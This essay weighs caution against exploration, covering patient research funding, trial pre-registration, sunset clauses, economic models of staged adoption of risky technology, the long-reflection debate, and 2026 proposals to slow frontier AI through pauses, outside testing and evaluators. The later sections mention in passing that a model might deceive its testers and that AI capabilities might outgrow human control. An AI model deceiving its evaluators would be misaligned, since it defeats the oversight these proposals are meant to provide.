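Other neglected options need patience more than money. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports biologists for several years at a time and tolerates early failure. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones on government grants, which were shorter and tied to particular projects. The institute's scientists wrote highly cited papers far more often and moved into new subjects more often. They also wrote more papers that hardly anyone cited. The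 institute chooses people it expects to do well, so its selection may explain some of the difference. A patient funder will also keep paying some people who never produce anything useful.

### Tests that people can trust

Quicker tests shorten the evaluation lag, but often by measuring a stand-in for what people care about, like the simulation that scored bus timetables in seconds. Making a test measure what people care about more accurately can help as much as making it faster.

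One method is to have researchers declare in advance what they will measure, so that they can't search the results afterwards for something favourable. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. From about 2000, researchers had to register their main measure publicly, and only 2 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because routine care had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect. Registration also means that researchers who find an unexpected benefit may have to run another trial before anyone believes it.

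### Commitments that end or come later

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. A sunset clause therefore guarantees another vote but not a real comparison with the alternatives, because by then agencies have built their work around the powers and nobody has tried doing without them. Expiry dates also discourage useful investment, since a firm may not build a factory under a rule that could disappear in four years.

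Governments can also wait before they set a standard. In 1987 European operators agreed on a single digital system for mobile phones, GSM, and Europeans soon had phones that worked across borders. American regulators later let several systems compete, which left Americans with incompatible networks for years. But it also left American carriers free to try CDMA, a different way of sharing radio frequencies that the American company Qualcomm demonstrated in 1989. CDMA worked so well that GSM's successor used a version of it, so Europe also benefited from a trial carried out elsewhere.

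### Different rules in different places

Separation works when places try different things long enough to produce results, and then compare them. Laboratory groups that worked apart before sharing did well for this reason. The comparison can mislead if the places already differed, as they did when China ran its trials mainly in richer areas.

Choosing the places by lottery solves that problem. In 1998 Mexico began paying poor rural mothers whose children went to school and had health checks. Officials randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join at once, and the other 186 joined about a year and a half later. School enrolment rose more in the villages that joined first, and this evidence helped the programme survive when a rival party won the presidency in 2000. But families in the later villages had to wait for the money. A lottery is also harder to arrange when the policy is a constitution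 or a currency, which villages can't adopt one by one.

### How slowly should a risky technology spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. Every sector can use the new technology, but it may turn out to be harmful. If it is, a "disaster" reveals the harm at a random time, and some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back to the old one.

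People learn simply by waiting. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still to come has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt first and the others should follow as confidence grows. A sector should adopt when its yearly gain exceeds

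chance of a disaster that year × chance of being stuck × value of all later losses

The example assumes that the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, that half of the adopting sectors would be stuck, and that a disaster would do yearly damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

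In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology spreads more slowly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's power. The table shows a sector in year 30 where the damage would be three times output. It measures everything in multiples of what the sector could produce that year with the old technology.

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
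|---|---|---|
| Gain from using it this year | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Expected loss from getting stuck | 0.29 | 2.33 |

Faster growth makes the gain about four times as large but the expected loss eight times as large. The sector should therefore wait at either growth rate, and will have to wait longer at the faster one.

Much of this comes from assuming that the damage lasts forever. At the example's discount rate of 4 per cent a year, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. If people could repair the damage within twenty years, the two figures would be nearly the same. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth justifies faster adoption. The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations rather than a timetable.

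In this model, private firms would adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could slow them down, but a single tax rate can't change which sectors go first, and the most harmful uses may be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that spreading disinformation could be good business for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. They propose a regulatory sandbox, which usually means a supervised trial with a limited number of customers, but here means that sectors with little potential for harm can use the technology freely while the rest wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox of this kind would be better than no regulation, but they don't show that a real regulator could find it, which would require knowing in advance roughly how dangerous each sector is.

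Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, with a 30 per cent chance that it also does 30 of damage in each. The chance of discovering any harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. In the second period, everyone adopts it unless someone has found harm.

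| Adoption in the first period | Average result if people can stop | Average result if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 58% | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Everyone | 8.0 | 2.0 |

If people can stop, adopting everywhere at once is best, even when the chance of harm is 40 per cent. At that chance, one period's use loses 2 on average, but the knowledge gained makes the two periods together worth 4. If people can't stop, adopting in a little over half of the economy is best.

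Which model fits better depends on the harm. Testers may be able to find out in a laboratory whether an AI system would help someone build a weapon, but not what ten years of using it does to schoolchildren. Even in the second case, if every school adopts the system, there is nothing to compare it with. Gans's model leaves out this drawback, which China also faced with its communes. Staged adoption keeps the comparison possible, but makes some schools wait for something that may be good.

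### Pausing a whole civilisation

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a very long delay of this kind for humanity. People would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to a low level. They would then spend centuries or more working out what is worth doing, a period he calls the long reflection. They would take large steps that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, only after that. MacAskill, who has also supported the idea, once suggested that the reflection might last a million years. If the choice would be permanent and the future is very long, even a delay of centuries could be a small loss by comparison.

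In Overcoming Bias' *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Robin Hanson objects that delaying change for a long reflection would itself impose uniformity. Small changes in what people do and want add up over a few decades and become extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require controlling ordinary life everywhere, which Hanson thinks would amount to a world government. He also argues that people would grow used to a static society and come to admire it, and that a small group could block the end of the reflection forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

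Ord wants much less control than that. He would prefer only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* similarly argues that people could keep making changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as they ruled out irreversible ones. Another replies that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that perhaps only extinction is strictly irreversible. Since lock-in comes in degrees, someone would have to decide how costly a change must be to reverse before the rules forbid it, and that person would have a great deal of power.

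A reflection that permitted only discussion would also lack much of the evidence it needed. Many questions about how to live are hard to settle without seeing how people fare under different arrangements, and Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. Letting communities keep trying different ways of life would help, but some of those trials would cause the changes that the reflection was supposed to postpone.

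In a later essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a more modest aim, which he calls "viatopia". This is an intermediate society on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests how people might get there in small steps. The country that leads in AI could stop developing its most advanced systems for one month, then decide at the end of each pause whether to extend it. Or it could invite every country to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with human-level AI, and they could agree on one that lasted only a year. At each renewal, decision-makers would know more than they do now and have better AI advice.

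This is the same process as MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one, but here it serves a better purpose. Like a ruler's hold on power, the pause could last indefinitely only if each period made the next renewal more likely. Critics might then refuse even the first month for fear that the pause would never end. The two versions differ in whether the people in charge can be removed and whether the arrangement ends when they fail to agree. A temporary constitution that stays in force until everyone accepts a new one would give a veto to whoever benefits from it.

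### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that progress, but they did not demand an immediate slowdown. In August, Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

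Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step plan in September and went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation. They cover risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of frontier development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the speed limit could be a 60- to 90-day wait before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successors.

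Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October it has also given six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, access similar to employees'. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, so the delay is partial.

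On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the limits could loosen over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

At the start of December 2026 these were still proposals and voluntary measures. Punto Informatico suggests that a law has a better chance in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but President Trump could veto it. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI. If it worked, the ban would itself be a lock-in, though its supporters would defend it as a way to prevent a worse one.

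These proposals all aim mainly at safety, and they would widen exploration only a little. A wait of 60 to 90 days might show whether a model deceives its testers, but it is shorter than a school year and far shorter than the time between elections, so it would improve the evaluation of AI models much more than the evaluation of their effects on society. It also wouldn't lead anyone to neglected kinds of AI. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, which adds to testing but not to the development of different designs.

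A binding law could help indirectly by reducing the pressure to race. If every company had to wait, one that spent another month on tests would lose less to its rivals, and slower approaches might become more attractive. But common rules can also narrow the search. OpenAI suggests setting thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A very different kind of AI might not have a comparable score, so companies could have a reason to stay with designs regulators know how to measure. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI wants its standards to accommodate different technical approaches, but that would take detailed rules.

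Dividing power between governments can also keep alternatives alive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws on AI. Without such a law, states could try different rules. However, a company that sells one model nationwide may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would leave little to compare.

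### What delay can cost

Delay postpones benefits as well as harms. If a new treatment would save 20,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 10,000 more deaths unless the extra testing prevented comparable harm. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he expects great benefits from AI and thinks people can build it safely.

Caution can also stop people from trying things. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it emerged that product liability law might be extended. Some of the missing implants might have injured patients, so the fall wasn't entirely a loss, but it shows that even the prospect of stricter rules can lead people to try fewer alternatives.

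Rivals may not wait either. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In the earlier example, the town could lose its chance to choose while still testing option A.

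ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this danger is smaller than it looks, because followers learn from the leader. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draw on American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. These conclusions depend on estimates of how much copying helps, which are hard to check. They also do little to reassure a company whose American rivals keep going. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, notes that OpenAI released new models that month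 too.

Companies that are ahead when a delay begins can use it to stay ahead. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that firms with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei's plan does nothing to restrain the officials who could stop AI development. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the supposedly independent evaluators would have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Both pages are hostile commentary, and a rule that benefits a company can also be good for everyone else. But the risk doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would put a company with $20 million out of business, and the smaller company may be the one developing an unusual alternative.

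Governments could reduce this risk by exempting small developers from the most expensive rules, paying for evaluators with public money, and making any delay expire unless legislators renew it. But a small developer can still build something dangerous, publicly funded evaluators may lack the expertise of those paid by companies, and a delay that expires automatically may end before the tests are finished.
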